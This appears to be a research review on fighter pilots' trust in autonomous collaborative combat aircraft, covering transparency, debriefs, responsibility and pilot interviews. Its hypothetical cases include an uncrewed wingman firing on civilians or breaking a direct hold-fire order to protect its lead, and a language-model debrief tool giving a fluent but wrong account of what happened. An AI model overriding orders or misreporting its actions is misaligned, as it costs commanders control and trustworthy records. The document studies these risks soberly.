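# Military aircrew and autonomous teammates: trust, ethical conduct and the explanations pilots expect

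## Autonomous aircraft, trust and explanation: what the terms mean

An autonomous teammate is a machine that works with people on a shared task and chooses its own actions within limits, without moment-to-moment human control. Air forces are now flight-testing one kind, the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters and follows a pilot's general orders. In early October 2026, an F-22 fighter pilot controlled a CCA in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot's high-level directives to a quarterback calling plays.

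Research on whether aircrew will trust autonomous aircraft takes most of its terms from the psychology of automation. The rest come from fighter squadrons, which have firm customs about who commands and who must account for what.

### The machines and the flight lead

The simplest of these systems, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), works inside a crewed fighter. It takes control only when a crash into the ground is imminent, and its single manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up hard. An automated pilot in a crewed aircraft can fly the route or do part of a copilot's work, while a person aboard can take back the controls. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has nobody aboard. The pilot supervising it may be miles away in another aircraft, busy with another fight, and may learn of a manoeuvre only after the CCA has begun it.

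Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe an autonomous system as one to which a person has delegated bounded authority to decide and act. They distinguish three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the machine takes no action until the human approves it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while the human receives updates and gives guidance. A human "out of the loop" may give some guidance at the start but none afterwards. A CCA under general orders mostly has a human "on the loop", though a broken radio link could leave the human "out of the loop". Auto GCAS reverses the roles, since the pilot flies and the machine monitors the pilot.

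Not every researcher would count all of these as teammates. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, reserves the term for machines that have a distinct role on the team, a significant degree of agency, and work that is interdependent with other members' work toward a common goal. Auto GCAS meets these criteria weakly at best. It is still relevant because fighter pilots have flown with it for years, but the attitudes they formed toward a machine that performs one manoeuvre may not carry over to one that performs thousands.

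Fighters fly in formation, typically in twos or fours. One pilot, the flight lead, commands, and the wingmen support the lead's plan. Callaghan writes in *The flight lead concept* that flight leads are responsible for the success of the mission and the safe return of everything in their charge, however small the formation. Rank does not determine who leads. According to Martin and Perry in *Fighter Feedback*, a lieutenant may lead a flight and afterwards criticise a colonel's flying. An uncrewed aircraft that joins the formation takes a wingman's place, so the flight lead becomes responsible for a member that nobody trained the way the squadron trains its pilots.

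### Trust and its grounds

Most of the field uses the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that another agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Someone who sits at a desk and reads about a drone is not exposed to harm from it, so what they report is closer to a prediction of how much they would trust the drone than to trust itself.

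An attitude is also different from an act. Some psychologists define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so, but in Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine. A pilot can trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long, and an overloaded pilot can hand a task to a system that he or she rather doubts. Questionnaires measure the attitude and cockpit recordings show the behaviour, so neither can substitute for the other.

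Lee and See take three grounds for trust from earlier work on trust between people. Ability is the skill to do the job, integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence is the extent to which the other party's intentions match one's own. For machines, they translate these into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). This translation loses some of the original meaning, because a machine's benevolence becomes the good will of its designers, and suiting the situation demands less than keeping to a principle under pressure. Hobbs and Li would go further and stop talking about ethical machines, because they think the term sets up unrealistic expectations; they prefer to speak of people using machines ethically. Still, the three grounds describe what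 a pilot perceives, and a pilot may well perceive a breach of principle whether or not the machine has principles.

Suppose a flight lead orders a CCA to destroy a radar truck but hold fire if civilians are close by. A bus pulls up, the CCA's camera fails to detect it, and the weapon kills the passengers. This is a malfunction, a failure of ability. Now suppose the camera detects the bus and the software correctly classifies the passengers as civilians, but the CCA fires anyway because its programming gives more weight to destroying the truck. The passengers die again, although every component worked. A better camera would prevent only the first disaster. A pilot can also work around a faulty camera by giving the aircraft other tasks, but a CCA that fires despite an order to spare civilians gives the pilot reason to doubt it in every task where restraint matters.

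Either event is a trust violation, an act that falls short of what the trusting person expected because of a lack of ability or a breach of principle. Trust repair is whatever someone does afterwards to restore trust, such as an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to improve. These are common between people, but it is much less clear what an apology from an aircraft would mean.

Writers for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in 2021 that naval aviators trust one another because they have all been through the same long training, and trust their aircraft because someone they know has signed off the preflight checks. An uncrewed wingman is a machine that also has to exercise judgement. Preflight checks can establish that its engine and radios work, but they are a poor guide to its judgement. Aircrew trust a human wingman's judgement because of training and a shared reputation.

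### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. Lee and See add that trust can be about right overall but wrong in particular cases. A pilot with well-calibrated trust might rely on a CCA to hold formation but not to identify targets, and might rely on it less when cloud blocks its camera.

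Overtrust in the air can kill. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. Undertrust does less obvious harm. Hobbs and Li note that pilots switch off systems that give too many false alarms or intervene unnecessarily, and a collision avoidance system that is off cannot prevent a collision. Undertrust also defeats the purpose of uncrewed wingmen. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the Air Force's idea of sending drones ahead of crewed fighters to carry the sensors forward and take the greater risk. A flight lead who doubts the drone will keep it at the back, leaving a person to take that risk instead.

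Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, distinguish good calibration from bad by comparing the machine's accuracy with the operator's response. Accepting a sound proposal is proper use, and overriding it is disuse. Accepting an unsound proposal is misuse, and overriding it with a good correction is proper disuse. Rightly rejecting a bad proposal but substituting another bad plan is error. A high acceptance rate is therefore uninformative unless one knows how many of the proposals were sound.

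### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is information that a system gives, while it works, about its goals, reasoning, confidence and limits. An explanation is an account of why it took a particular action. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes the two mainly by timing, with transparency displayed live and explanation given afterward. If a CCA turns for home, showing its fuel state and new heading on the pilot's screen is transparency. An account after landing of why it turned then, rather than five minutes later, is an explanation. The two can overlap, because a system can also give its reasons before a decision if the pilot has time to take them in.

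Engineers sometimes also use "transparent", confusingly, to describe a device that works so smoothly that the user forgets it is there. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this sense "seeing through". They contrast it with "seeing into", where the machine is conspicuous because it shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Studies of autonomous teammates nearly always use the word in the "seeing into" sense.

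The most common scheme for deciding what to show comes from Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They adapted it from a theory of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. Their scheme has three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
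- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning behind the action and the constraints that the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

For a CCA on a search, level 1 might be a line on the map showing a turn north. Level 2 would add that a radar signal came from the north and that the southern route crosses a missile battery's range. Level 3 would add an arrival time, the odds of finding the radar, and the fuel left for the trip home.

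A display need not show all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. They also warn against expecting transparency to raise trust, because a good display should make an operator trust an unreliable machine less. A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, summarised by the National Academies, fits this view. Participants accepted or rejected an agent's recommendations. When the display added reasoning to the basic information, correct acceptance rose by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty as well mostly helped participants reject bad recommendations, raising correct rejection by a further 14% but correct acceptance by only 2%.

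Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, at least when people supervised an agent or answered its proposals. About half of the experiments had military settings, but only one involved an automated wingman in formation with a human pilot, so it is harder to say how far the results apply to a fighter cockpit.

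Researchers also disagree about when aircrew should receive explanations. Some argue that machines which keep learning will change beyond what their operators were trained on, so operators will need more information in real time. Others reply that a pilot in combat has no attention to spare, so the information must come in the briefing beforehand or the review afterwards. The National Academies committee took an intermediate position, that people under time pressure will decide from the live display and explanations will mostly help them understand the machine better next time. The committee also cited evidence that explanations can increase reliance even when they contain nothing substantively new. An explanation that pleases aircrew may therefore fail to improve the calibration of their trust, or may worsen it.

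### The debrief

Fighter pilots already have a place for explanations in the debrief, a post-flight review in which aircrew reconstruct what happened and find the causes of the errors that mattered most. Martin and Perry describe a 50-minute training flight, with six to ten minutes of combat, that could take more than four hours to debrief. Roth and Gogalniceanu (2026) write in *The Fighter Pilot Debrief* that pilots may spend half an hour on a one-minute fight, going through it four to six seconds at a time. The practice extends beyond the United States. In Finland, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues write in *Improving pilots' tactical decisions in air combat training* that trainee fighter pilots do much of their learning in the debrief.

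The flight lead runs the debrief. After a short reconstruction of events, the lead picks out the errors that changed the fight, or could have, and takes them in order. In the procedure Martin and Perry describe, the lead states the error, checks that the wingman agrees it was one, asks open questions about what the wingman perceived at the time, names the root cause, and works out a fix with the team. Afterwards the lead reviews his or her own decisions. Successes are examined in the same way, since Roth and Gogalniceanu's list of standard questions includes what went right and why.

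The root cause must be an input error (the pilot misread the situation), a decision error (the pilot read it correctly but chose badly) or an output error (the pilot chose well but flew it badly). If a wingman turns the wrong way, the recording of the flight path might look identical in all three cases, but each needs a different fix, so the lead has to find out what the wingman saw and meant to do. Aircrew come to expect a reason for every decision because they have spent years in debriefs where "it just happened" was not an acceptable answer and the reason determined what everyone practised next. The same categories would separate the two CCAs in the bus example. The one whose camera missed the bus made an input error, and the one that fired despite a correct picture made a decision error.

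An uncrewed wingman cannot answer the lead's questions as a human pilot would. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs, said in 2026 that software engineers had been searching through code after demonstrations, and that this would not work in a pilot debrief. Pflughoeft reported that Jensen wanted to ask a large language model what the autonomy did at a given moment and why. His unit received a prototype for testing that July. Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes it as a tool for questioning a CCA's mission data as though its pilot were in the room.

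A human wingman explaining a decision may misremember it but did make it, whereas a language model that reads the flight data afterwards had no part in it. The model's account could be fluent and wrong. The developers themselves list hallucination (confident invention by a language model) among the obstacles to pilots' trust. If a squadron relied on a wrong account in a debrief, it would fix the wrong thing.

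This raises three questions about aircrew and autonomous teammates. How do aircrew judge a machine's conduct, and do they judge it more harshly for breaching a principle than for a malfunction that does the same damage? What explanation do they want when it does something unexpected, and do they want it in the cockpit or in the debrief? Does either the judgement or the explanation affect whether a flight lead sends the machine ahead, keeps it back or leaves it on the ground?

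## Arguments over whether a machine wingman can act ethically, and who answers for it

If an autonomous wingman bombs the wrong building, investigators can question the flight lead who commanded the formation, but there is no human wingman to question about releasing the weapon. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, wondered whether the person to hold accountable was the user, the designer, the tester or somebody in the chain of command. He thought the laws of war were clear enough, but he could not yet see a mechanism for holding people to them.

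Most of the work on this question is argument by engineers, philosophers and lawyers, with a few experiments on people who were not aircrew.

### Ethical machines or ethical use

In *Responsible (use of) AI*, Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) at the Air Force Research Laboratory share and expand on Hobbs and Li's objection to calling machines ethical. They place the duty of good conduct on the people who design, test and use the machine. They consider AI poorly suited to ethical judgement, which depends on knowing who is present, what they value and how norms shift with the situation.

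Lyons and colleagues (2023) borrow a three-level scale of machine morality. An operational machine has no social awareness and inherits its makers' values. A functional machine responds to morally relevant features of a situation through coded rules, and an artificial moral agent could reflect on its own conduct. They confine their argument to the operational level because they think the other two are technically immature. However, a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) with a rule to hold fire near civilians arguably already fits the functional description. Their argument is therefore stronger when it concerns authority.

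In one example, a rescue robot finds a victim, announces that it wants to help, and then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. People who state an intention are usually free to act on it. A CCA might not be, for instance if its display read "protecting lead" while its software prevented it from leaving its assigned airspace.

The remedies Lyons and colleagues propose all depend on people: teaching ethics and the basics of AI to developers, commanders and users; documenting what a model was trained on and where it fails; designing interfaces around human values; training people and machines together; and adding run time assurance. Run time assurance uses a simpler program to check the output of a complex controller and override it when it would cross a limit. Auto GCAS works this way, with the pilot as the complex controller. Lyons and colleagues admit that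 the method suits safety better than ethics. Hitting the ground is easy to define, but a rule for whether a car may cut off one driver to avoid hitting another is much harder to write.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposite view in 2009. Johnson (2023) quotes him in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* as convinced that battlefield robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. The two views are closer than they sound, because Lyons and colleagues could accept that a machine might well obey a hold-fire rule more consistently than a frightened pilot, and still credit whoever wrote the rule.

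The responsible-use view is weaker at identifying who is responsible. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) insists that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of an autonomous weapon, so responsibility never disappears. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Kendall's question about who in that chain should be held accountable.

### Safe, trusted and ethical use

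Hobbs and Li distinguish trust from safety and ethics, which people often confuse with it. They define safety as freedom from harm during operations, and ethics as the rules that societies make for the just use of technology. Trust is an attitude, so a system can do well on one of the three and badly on the others.

Auto GCAS shows that pilots can use a system safely even when their trust in it is fragile. It had saved 13 pilots by late 2023, but Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who expected that a single mistake by the system would lead pilots to switch it off. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that use can also be unsafe without any distrust, since crews can hardly distrust a feature they have never heard of. Citing US accident investigators, Hobbs and Li attribute the crashes partly to poor training and to information that flight crews never received.

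Hobbs and Li also say that a use can be ethical without being safe or trusted. They give no aviation example, but suppose a CCA flies ahead of a formation to destroy a missile battery, with orders to hold fire unless it can rule out civilians nearby. It cannot, so it holds fire, and the battery shoots at the fighters behind. Holding fire was ethical, but it put the crews in more danger, and the flight lead may not want that CCA in front again.

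The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) that a weapon that strikes less reliably may be the more ethical one if it misses opportunities because of safeguards for civilians. He adds that peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that a unit fighting an equally strong enemy would trust. A single trustworthiness rating would not show a squadron why a weapon misses opportunities or how trust in it depends on the mission.

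### Agent, deed and consequence

The agent-deed-consequence model describes how people reach a moral judgement. They consider the character and intentions of the person who acted (agent), whether the act respected the relevant duties and rules (deed), and what came of it (consequence). Each part corresponds to a tradition in ethics: virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. *Ethics in human–AI teaming* applies the model to machines and proposes a simple calculation for it. Score each part from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), multiply by a weight for its importance, and add:

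moral value = (agent weight × A) + (deed weight × D) + (consequence weight × C)

Suppose a flight lead has ordered that nobody attack near a certain village without permission. A launcher beside the village is about to fire at the lead. The wingman attacks without asking, destroys the launcher and injures nobody.

The deed scores 1 because it broke a direct order, and the consequence scores 4 because it was good. With a human wingman, the agent score depends on his motive. He might score 4 if he wanted to save the lead, but 1 if he wanted a kill to his name. With illustrative weights of 0.3 for the agent, 0.3 for the deed and 0.4 for the consequence, the protective wingman scores 3.1 overall and the ambitious one 2.2. A debrief would try to find out which motive he had.

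A CCA in the wingman's place would have protected the lead because its software gave that a value larger than the penalty for breaking the order. That is an objective, but not a motive in the sense that the human wingman had one. The pilot could instead use the intentions of the designers, who presumably meant to protect aircrew, or those of the flight lead, but the lead had ordered the opposite. Leaving the agent out and rescaling the other two weights gives about 2.7, which falls between the two human cases and reflects neither.

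People may judge a machine's intentions by what its makers tell them. Lyons and colleagues report that, in their earlier experiments, people trusted a robot more when researchers described it as self-sacrificing, and that describing good intent raised trust most when the robot also had the most freedom to act on it. A short description on a cockpit display might also raise pilots' trust in a CCA, even if nothing in the software corresponded to it.

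Evidence for the model comes from a later study listed with *Ethics in human–AI teaming*, in which professional philosophers read descriptions of everyday driving decisions and judged how acceptable they were. The driver's character, obedience to traffic rules and the outcome each affected their judgements, and some of these effects depended on one another. The participants were neither pilots nor users of the systems in question, and ordinary traffic is very different from a strike near a village. The study supports the idea that people weigh all three parts of the model, but it cannot show how aircrew would judge a machine with no motive.

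### Does a human-like machine blur responsibility?

Johnson bases his objection on the human tendency to attribute minds to things. He expects soldiers to be especially prone to this because they have strong reasons to understand their machines and may depend on them to survive. He argues that crew members who think of a CCA as an agent that makes decisions may feel less responsible for what the team does and use the machine as a scapegoat. A court that treated the machine as a moral agent would also find it harder to attribute a war crime to anyone. Johnson acknowledges that his argument is largely speculative. He draws mostly on civilian research and calls the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour anecdotal.

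Two sets of civilian experiments offer conflicting evidence on the claim. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) found in a laboratory that people could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating a morally sensitive decision to a machine than to another person, which is roughly what Johnson fears.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, with no indication of which member caused it. They held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when asked to imagine being that human, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. The researchers traced the effect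 to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. Whether participants thought it had a mind did not explain the result.

The results may differ because Feier and colleagues studied people who handed a decision over, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues described people who shared the work. A flight lead does some of both. If perceived autonomy drives the effect, a CCA that picks its own manoeuvres might also draw more of the blame than a lending program does. None of these studies involved aircrew, and the lending studies only asked people to imagine working in a team. Still, they raise the possibility, which Johnson's argument leaves out, that a flight lead may take too much of the blame.

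### Does the pilot have time to supervise?

The question of who is responsible matters most when the pilot had no real chance to intervene. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) considers a pilot who supervises up to five armed drones while flying and fighting. Enemark grants that a nearby pilot has an advantage over an operator on another continent, because the control signal arrives a few seconds sooner. But if a drone quickly sends a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that it has wrongly labelled a civilian airliner as a threat.

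Enemark uses the term "forced trust" for cases where people accept a machine's answer because they have no time to do anything else, though in this report's terms that is reliance without much trust. He thinks this probably happened when operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it after it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies.

It also undermines the case for blaming the operator. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a person is morally blameworthy only if they know the situation, can intervene and have control over their own decision. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) describes operators who lose all three because of their diminished role in a decision system. These operators are "cooked", whereas "bad" soldiers knowingly do wrong and "mad" ones have lost their moral bearings. *Don't blame me* (2026), in which participants oversaw simulated drone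 flights under time pressure, argues that giving overseers a choice between one suitable and one plainly unsuitable action is not enough to make them responsible.

Kendall's own statements show the difficulty. In 2024 he said the Air Force would keep meaningful human control over the use of force. In December 2023 he had said a human could supervise the AI but would lose by trying to intervene.

In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that a CCA flying ahead can draw the missiles that would otherwise force the pilot to turn and defend, which may give the pilot a few more seconds to look for civilians or call off the strike. But the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, and more becomes feasible as the pilot gains time and information. A mistake that was excusable in the confusion of a fight may then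 count as carelessness. The pilot would also have to notice when jamming or deception had corrupted the CCA's reports. The time saving remains unproven until someone runs the trials Khachatryan wants, which would use jamming, decoys and civilian traffic to test whether pilots can verify targets and abort while supervising.

Another answer is to make the important decisions before take-off. Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with command, so that a human commander states the purpose and the limits and the machine chooses its actions within them, even if jamming cuts the link. Devitt proposes advance control directives, modelled on the instructions patients leave for future medical care. Both ideas give people time to think, but they move responsibility toward whoever set the limits, who may not be the pilot in the air. Command of this kind also depends on mutual trust between people,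 and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust.

### Humans as handlers

Wood's July 2026 proposal starts with machines that nobody can fully understand. He doubts that explanations will solve the problem, since an explanation helps only someone who already trusts it, and a wrong one may do more harm than no explanation. He points out that people also trust one another without fully understanding each other, and he attributes this largely to familiarity. For example, a dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do.

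Wood therefore suggests that soldiers treat an autonomous system at first somewhat as a handler treats a military dog. The dog is trained and mostly reliable, but it can act on its own and against the handler's wishes. (Some pilots prefer to compare the relationship to one between parent and child.) The system's handler would join its training, try to trick it into failing, and learn which situations confuse it. In the field, the handler would decide whether to release it and would refuse if the risk to civilians was too great. Afterwards, the handler would help to diagnose faults and have a say in retraining. Wood concludes that the handler is responsible for what happens after the system is released, because judging when to release it is the handler's job.

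Wood also describes where the comparison between dogs and machines fails. A fault in networked software can spread to many aircraft at once, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Dogs fail because of fear or frenzy, while machines fail because of bad data or enemy interference. Soldiers may also grow too attached to a machine they are supposed to be willing to lose. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He suggests keeping the same software with the same handler and treating the airframe as replaceable.

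That suggestion is hard to apply to the aircraft now flying. Gerald Mako reports in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) that in February 2026 a YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's CCAs, switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight. Khachatryan notes that updates also change how such aircraft behave. A pilot might know one version well but have to work with another on the next sortie, or partway through the same one. A pilot may also have to watch several CCAs during combat, whereas a dog handler normally watches one animal.

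Being responsible for a system as its handler also doesn't automatically make someone to blame for what goes wrong. A handler who released a badly tested system without looking into it deserves blame, but one who trained with it for months and met a fault that nobody could have foreseen may have to account for the decision without being guilty of anything. Squadrons already hold flight leads accountable in roughly this second way, and Wood's proposal would be easier to accept if it were limited to that. He offers no experiment, and he says that only research on real teams can settle whether explanations help handlers or dull their instincts.

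### What explanation a pilot is owed

On the responsible-use view, pilots should get much of the explanation before the flight, including the conditions in which the developers trained and tested the CCA, how often it failed, and what its safety monitor will override. After an incident, the pilot needs to know who chose the rule that led the aircraft to fire, not only that the aircraft "decided to fire". Under Hobbs and Li's distinctions, evidence of safety does not answer a question about ethics, so a low crash rate would do little to explain why a CCA fired near a village.

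Under the agent-deed-consequence model, the CCA's developers would report the aircraft's objective, the rule it followed or broke, and the predicted result. They should leave out claims of loyalty or regret, because these would invent a motive the aircraft doesn't have. Johnson's concern about scapegoats is another reason to omit them.

If Enemark is right about time, a live explanation is useful only if the pilot can read it and still stop the weapon. If the pilot can't, they are owed a record instead. Khachatryan asks for tamper-evident logs of the software version, what the sensors sent to the pilot, when each warning appeared, and any override or hesitation. Such a log could show that a pilot ignored a warning, or that the warning came too late for anyone to act on it.

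Wood would put experience with the machine ahead of any of these accounts. In his view, a handler does not need to see all of the software's reasoning but must know where it tends to fail and, after a failure, must learn why it happened and what the technicians changed. A pilot who first works with a CCA on the day of the mission lacks most of what Wood thinks a handler needs, however good the CCA's explanations are.

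## Interviews and surveys: what aircrew say they expect

Wood's comparison between an autonomous system and a military dog came from philosophical argument. *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) is based on 14 interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots described a relationship closer to that of a parent with a child, in which the machine was still developing.

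Other researchers have asked more people narrower questions, including 166 fighter pilots and nearly 600 officers and cadets. Almost all of them were judging an autonomous teammate they had imagined or read about, because squadrons did not yet have one.

### Parents of a developing machine

The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer works from a prepared set of topics but follows up on whatever the pilot brings up. Lopez and colleagues then did a thematic analysis, marking the ideas that recurred in what people said and grouping them into themes. This method is good for finding ideas that nobody would have thought to include in a questionnaire. A form that offered only "tool", "subordinate" and "teammate" would not have let pilots choose "child". But because the researchers do the grouping, "parental role" may be their name for a pattern rather than a phrase every pilot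 used.

Pilots who see themselves as the machine's parents would feel responsible for its behaviour, and they might still trust it after an unethical act. If the CCA detected the bus, classified the passengers as civilians and fired anyway, a pilot who thinks of it as a child would probably first hold responsible whoever let it near the bus, which could be the pilot. Johnson feared the opposite, that crews would use the machine as a scapegoat. The pilots' attitude is closer to the findings of the lending experiments, in which people held a human more responsible when the other team member was an AI. Pilots have a better reason than lenders to feel this way, since a flight lead already answers for everyone in the formation.

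This may reflect low expectations rather than forgiveness, since a pilot who expects little moral judgement from a new machine has little reason to be disappointed. A forgiving pilot and one with low expectations could both truthfully tell an interviewer that the incident had not lowered their trust, but the difference would matter in a squadron. A pilot who had trusted the CCA and forgave it might send it ahead again the next day, while one who had never trusted it near civilians would continue to keep it away from them.

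The pilots' tolerance also had a limit. Once they felt that the machine had matured, an unethical act would probably lower their trust.

A CCA's maturity is hard to judge because it has no equivalent of the checkrides and upgrades that mark a human wingman's progress. The whole squadron knows about those milestones, and pilots view a new lieutenant's mistake differently from a flight lead's. If a CCA has flown a thousand sorties and then receives new software, one pilot might consider it experienced while another considers it new, and they would judge the same act differently. The squadron's own decisions may settle the matter in practice, because pilots would presumably regard an aircraft as mature once their commanders had cleared it for combat. Pilots would then show most of their patience during testing and training, when few civilians are at risk, and have little left for the first wartime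 mistake.

That reading would also explain an apparent conflict with the evidence on Auto GCAS. The pilot whom Hobbs and Li cite expected pilots to switch that system off after a single mistake. Parents do not treat a child that way, but Auto GCAS reached squadrons as a finished product. Another possible explanation is that a mistake by Auto GCAS can kill the pilot relying on it, whereas a CCA's ethical failures mostly harm other people. Pilots may find it easier to be patient about harm to others.

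Before trusting a mature machine again after a breach, the pilots in the interviews would want to understand its processing and would expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. They also worried that they would not understand a machine's processing even if somebody showed it to them. Lopez and colleagues describe a duality between an infantilised teammate that cannot bear moral weight and an advanced machine whose decisions may be too complex to follow. A pilot may therefore start holding the machine to account at about the time its reasons become too complex for the pilot to understand.

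It is easier to show aircrew that the software has improved than to help them understand it. A squadron can see whether a corrected version holds fire in a hundred simulated villages where the old version fired, even without following the software's reasoning. A message saying only that the aircraft will do better next time would be much weaker evidence. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* describes a laboratory task in which a simulated teammate's apologies and denials did not repair trust after ethical violations. A review of the wider research, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, recommends something close to what the pilots asked for, which is that AI teammates make their reasoning and corrective actions visible when trust is under threat. It also warns that social cues can inflate people's expectations and deepen their disappointment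 when errors follow.

The request also fits how aircrew debrief, where finding the cause of an error is only useful if it leads to a fix. A lead and a human wingman can agree on the fix that afternoon and fly it the next morning. The fix for a CCA would usually have to come from its software developers, so the pilot would have to wait for it and then either test it or take someone else's word that it worked. The comparison with parents doesn't hold here, since parents do most of the correcting themselves.

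### What 166 fighter pilots thought would go wrong

An older and much larger set of interviews covered what might stop pilots from trusting such an aircraft. Researchers working with the Air Force Research Laboratory visited nine F-16 units, four of them outside the continental United States, and two F-22 units. They interviewed 131 F-16 pilots, who averaged 836 flight hours, and 35 F-22 pilots, who averaged 372. According to the laboratory's slides on the National Academies website, its wider programme of pilot interviews and surveys on ground collision avoidance took place in 2015–2018.

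Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and it began with the ground collision avoidance technology already on the pilots' own aircraft. The pilots then read descriptions of two future systems. One was an automatic air-collision avoidance system, which predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and takes control if two of them are about to hit each other. It had already been through flight tests. The other was an autonomous wingman, still only a concept, that would fly its own manoeuvres and obey high-level commands from the flight lead. For each system, the interviewers asked what the biggest barrier to trust would be, and pilots could name more than one. The main answers were these:

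| | Air-collision avoidance system | Autonomous wingman |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilots (131) | Reliability, data connections between aircraft, interference with the pilot's flying | Added workload, reliability, no human decision maker |
| F-22 pilots (35) | Interference with the pilot's flying, tactical disadvantage in combat | Added workload, no human decision maker, ability to adapt to new constraints |

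Fighter pilots often fly close to other aircraft on purpose, for instance to practise dogfighting or to inspect another jet for battle damage, and they did not want the collision system pulling them away. Some feared that in close formation it might dodge one aircraft by steering into another. Others doubted the data links, particularly when the second aircraft did not carry the same equipment. Engineers can work on all of these problems by making the system more accurate and reducing false alarms. Pilots said they could see the system's value as a last resort if it was very reliable and interfered little.

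The pilots' top concern about the wingman was workload. A fighter pilot already has to fly, follow the fight, talk on the radio and manage weapons, and the pilots expected leading a machine to add to that work. The interviewers recorded workload as a barrier to trust because pilots named it when asked for one, but a pilot could trust a machine and still not want the extra work. This suggests that the pilots were answering a broader question about whether they would want the machine along.

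The same worry makes it harder to meet the wish for understanding that Lopez and colleagues found, at least in the cockpit.

Both groups of pilots raised the lack of a human decision maker. They worried that the wingman would choose wrongly in a difficult situation, and asked who would be accountable if it did. The F-22 pilots' doubts about adaptability are related. If a formation had briefed an attack from the south and then learned by radio that friendly troops had moved into the area, a good human wingman would realize without being told that half the plan was off. The pilots were unsure that a machine would work this out. They also mentioned that an enemy might hack the wingman, and that it might fly into them.

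The pilots judged the collision system mainly on whether it would work, while for the wingman they also considered what it would be trying to do and who would answer for it. The wingman's greater freedom of action may explain these moral concerns, since the collision system has one manoeuvre and the wingman would have a great many. But the collision system was also a real machine with test results, and people tend to have vaguer and broader worries about something that does not exist yet. Because the two systems differed in both ways, this comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered.

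The pilots seemed to want the wingman to think and respond like a human. The interviewers thought this was probably the wrong aim, and that a flight lead would gain more from a machine whose strengths differed from a pilot's. They recommended teaching pilots how the wingman sets and ranks its goals, then training them with it in scenarios designed to test its limits. They reasoned that a pilot who knows the rules behind the machine's behaviour can predict what it will do in a situation new to both.

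The pilots also saw benefits in the idea. They liked the prospect of fewer people in harm's way and suggested using the wingman against especially risky targets, to carry extra weapons and sensors, or to jam missile batteries. Some saw a role for AI throughout the mission, from planning to debrief. These answers suggest that a flight lead who doubts a drone might still send it forward, precisely because no crew would die if it were lost. That reasoning works well enough for a jammer, but if the drone carries a bomb, a malfunction could kill people on the ground, which is worse than losing the aircraft.

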